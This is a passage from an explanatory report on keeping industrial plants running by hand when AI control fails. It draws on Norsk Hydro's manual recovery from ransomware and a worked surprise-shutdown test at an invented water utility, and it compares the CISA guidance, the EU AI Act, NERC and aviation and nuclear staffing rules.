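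Many of the people who kept the plants going did not normally make aluminium. At the company's largest aluminium plant, in Cressona, Pennsylvania, sales staff put on safety gear and carried paper orders to the factory floor. The plant's manager, Michael Hammer, slept there for the first week. Pensioners near the plant in Magnor, Norway, came out of retirement to print and sort orders. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, says some retired employees were useful because they knew the old paper system. Microsoft published the article and helped Hydro recover, so it had an interest in presenting the recovery as a success, but BloombergQuint gives a similar account.

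Workers could run many of the machines by hand, but at first they did not know what to make. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies and uses software to track orders and show employees which die to take off the shelf. At Cressona, staff had to phone customers and ask them to resend their orders by text message or to private email addresses. They then printed the orders using old computers from a storeroom.

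Much of the office work also had no manual substitute. Hydro paid 5,000 employees in Brazil by copying the previous month's payroll, which was about 90% accurate. Billing fell behind, and the company postponed its full quarterly results until June. When a reporter visited in September 2019, the Magnor plant was running its production line with a Danish-language copy of the software from a similar plant in Denmark, because it had lost its own.

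This may explain why Extruded Solutions suffered most. Workers can run a plant from memory if it makes the same metal every day, but they need records to make thousands of different parts to order. Another possible explanation is that the infection damaged more computers in that division.

Manual work limited the losses but did not prevent them. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) reports that Extruded Solutions sold 333,000 tonnes in the quarter, 29,000 fewer than a year earlier. The infection affected only the last 13 days of the quarter, when normal sales would have been about 52,000 tonnes. If it had caused the entire fall, the division would have lost more than half of those sales. The true share was lower because Hydro had already planned to sell less. Hydro also sold from stock, so deliveries overstated what the plants could make. Hydro estimates the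 total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, while Briggs gives a somewhat lower figure of nearly $71 million.

According to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 25*, no safety incidents were reported in the first week. This is a good result for people doing unfamiliar work on heavy machinery, although tired staff with no computers may not report every minor incident.

Before Hydro's servers went off, a senior colleague told Hammer to print as much as he could. Hydro would have avoided a lot of trouble if it had already had an offline copy of its orders, machine settings and telephone numbers. Any company can make one cheaply by saving this information every night on a computer with no network connection. The copy would be up to a day old, but that is much better than asking every customer to send an order again. The invented water utility would need to save its valve positions, pump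 settings and chemical doses.

Both recoveries relied on people and equipment that predated the automation, so they are less reassuring for a company whose staff have never worked without it.

### A fallback test for the water utility

The water utility can switch off the AI system without warning its operators and see whether they could take over. HSE's staffing assessment is a paper check of whether a crew could respond in time, and a live test adds measured response times.

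The utility first runs an announced rehearsal. For the real test, it chooses a day with ordinary demand and well-filled reservoirs. All alarms and automatic safety shut-offs stay on, and a separate team is ready to restore the AI system if any reservoir falls to 45%. The team disables the simpler controller, because the test is meant to find out what people can do, and removes the AI system's forecasts from the screens so that the operators can't keep using them.

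An observer starts a clock when the AI system shuts down. The crew has stable manual control from the moment every reservoir level, water pressure and chlorine reading is within its limits, provided they all stay there for 30 minutes. The observer also asks the crew to do or demonstrate each of 40 tasks that the utility would need to do during a day without AI.

The test takes place in mild conditions, so the utility has to compare the results with the worst case. If the AI system fails when a reservoir is at 40% and demand is at its peak, the crew has two hours before the level falls to 20%. The utility tests all five of its crews.

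| Crew | Minutes to notice the failure | Minutes to stable manual control | Tasks nobody in the crew could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 70 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 85 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| D | 25 | 150 | 6 |
| E | 9 | 95 | 4 |

Crew D would have run out of time by half an hour, even though the average time of 92 minutes looks safe. The crew noticed the failure late because the screen kept showing the AI system's last commands as if they were current. An alarm for old data would save about 20 minutes, which would still leave crew D about 10 minutes short, so the crew also needs more practice.

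Every crew failed at three tasks, and hiring more operators would not have helped with any of them. They could not open a bypass valve because its handwheel had seized. They also could not work out the chemical dose for muddy river water, or plan the next day's pumping without the AI system's demand forecast. The utility can repair the valve, print a table of doses and keep a simple spreadsheet for planning.

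The test also shows that manual operation takes 180 minutes of work every hour. Each of the 12 pumping stations needs ten minutes, the treatment works needs 35, and phone calls and records need 25. Three operators would have no time to spare, while four would be busy 75% of the time. The utility therefore needs two people on call in addition to the two on shift.

During the hour before the reserves arrive, the two operators have 120 minutes between them for 180 minutes of work. If they leave eight stations at a fixed speed, the work falls to 100 minutes. They can do this for about an hour because the reservoirs absorb the difference between what the pumps supply and what customers use.

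Given what happened in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro, the utility should also plan for weeks of manual operation. Keeping four operators on duty around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week. Ten qualified people would each have to work 67 hours, which is far too much. The utility should train four more, perhaps maintenance engineers or recent retirees, to bring that down to 48 hours each.

The utility could also reduce that work by giving six of the stations simpler controllers. Three operators could then handle the remaining 120 minutes of work per hour, and the ten existing staff would work about 50 hours a week. But this plan fails if the same fault disables the simpler controllers, so the utility should still have some of the extra people.

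Five tests are too few to prove that the arrangement is reliable. Even if all five crews passed next time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). The completion times are more informative than the number of passes, because a crew that finishes in 60 minutes has a comfortable margin and one that finishes in 115 does not. The utility should also repeat the test at night and on public holidays, when help is furthest away.

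### What the guidance of December 2025 recommends

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners comes close to recommending this kind of preparation. It warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Its remedies include clear procedures and training in checking an AI system's output against another source, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or the operator's own senses.

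Under the guidance, companies should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Its strongest warning is about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Controllers like the one at Yokkaichi, which acts by itself within a narrow range, do not clearly break this advice, because the advice is to limit such control rather than ban it.

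The guidance also calls for fail-safes that return any process under AI control to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance how poor an AI system's output has to be before they stop using the system, and their emergency plans should include ways to bypass or replace it. They should also list the other equipment that depends on it. In the water utility's test, that list would show what else will stop when the AI is switched off.

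None of this guidance is legally binding. It also lacks the numbers needed to test a fallback, such as a minimum number of operators, a time limit for taking over and a schedule for practising manual control. A company could follow the guidance by writing a good procedure without ever testing it.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act, which is binding, classifies some AI in critical infrastructure as "high-risk". Sharma and Pursiainen explain that this covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property. Companies that supply such systems will have to document them, show that they meet the Act's requirements, monitor them in use and report serious incidents. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide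 turnover, whichever is higher.

It is not always clear what counts as a safety component. An AI system that shuts down a pump at a dangerous pressure probably counts, but one that only chooses the cheapest hours for pumping may not, even though a bad schedule could empty a reservoir. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

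Article 14 of the Act requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness may not help much if training cannot prevent the bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

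A system can meet Article 14 and still leave a plant without a workable fallback. The water utility's AI system could have a reliable stop button, but the Act does not set a minimum number of operators or require the utility to show that they can run the pumps after pressing it. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm certain decisions, but only when AI has identified someone from biometric data such as a face.

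These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law passed that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Under the Act's transitional rules, systems already on the market by the deadline are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A utility that installs an AI system earlier in 2027 could use it for years without having to meet them.

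### Rules for grids, aircraft and nuclear plants

The binding rule closest to the water utility's test applies to North American power grids. NERC, which writes their reliability standards, requires organisations such as balancing authorities to have a backup for the functions of their main control centre and to be able to bring it into full operation within two hours, under standard EOP-008. Every year they must test this, record how long the switch takes and run the backup for at least two hours.

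The NERC test has a time limit and a written result, both of which the December 2025 guidance lacks. But the backup centre usually has its own automation, so operators can pass without controlling anything by hand. If both centres used the same AI model, the test would not reveal that a defect in the model could disable both. NERC also requires certified operators in the control room, but it sets no general minimum number of operators.

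Air traffic control is not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure. The EU regulates aviation safety under a separate law, which the 2026 amendments also changed, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The EU is to set detailed requirements for AI in aviation through that law.

US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, and pilots have to practise specific manoeuvres by hand in a full simulator, including flying without a reliable airspeed reading. A conventional US nuclear power station with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift, all of whom take an operating test every year. These rules apply whether or not a company uses AI, though none of them was written for it.

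| Rule | Binding? | Minimum number of staff? | Test of manual operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, December 2025 | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | No | No |
| NERC standard on backup control centres | Yes | No | No, but a yearly timed test of the backup |
| US airline rules | Yes | Two pilots | Yes, manual flying in a simulator |
| US rules for conventional nuclear plants | Yes | Yes, depending on the number of reactors | A yearly operating test, not specifically without automation |

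A regulator that wanted a fallback test for AI in water works or refineries could adapt the NERC standard. The adapted standard would require companies to switch the AI off once a year, record how long the operators took to reach stable control, and list the tasks the operators could not do. A fixed minimum crew would be harder to justify across an industry, because a plant with good simple controllers may need half as many people as one without them. The regulator could instead require each company to employ as many operators as its own test shows it needs.
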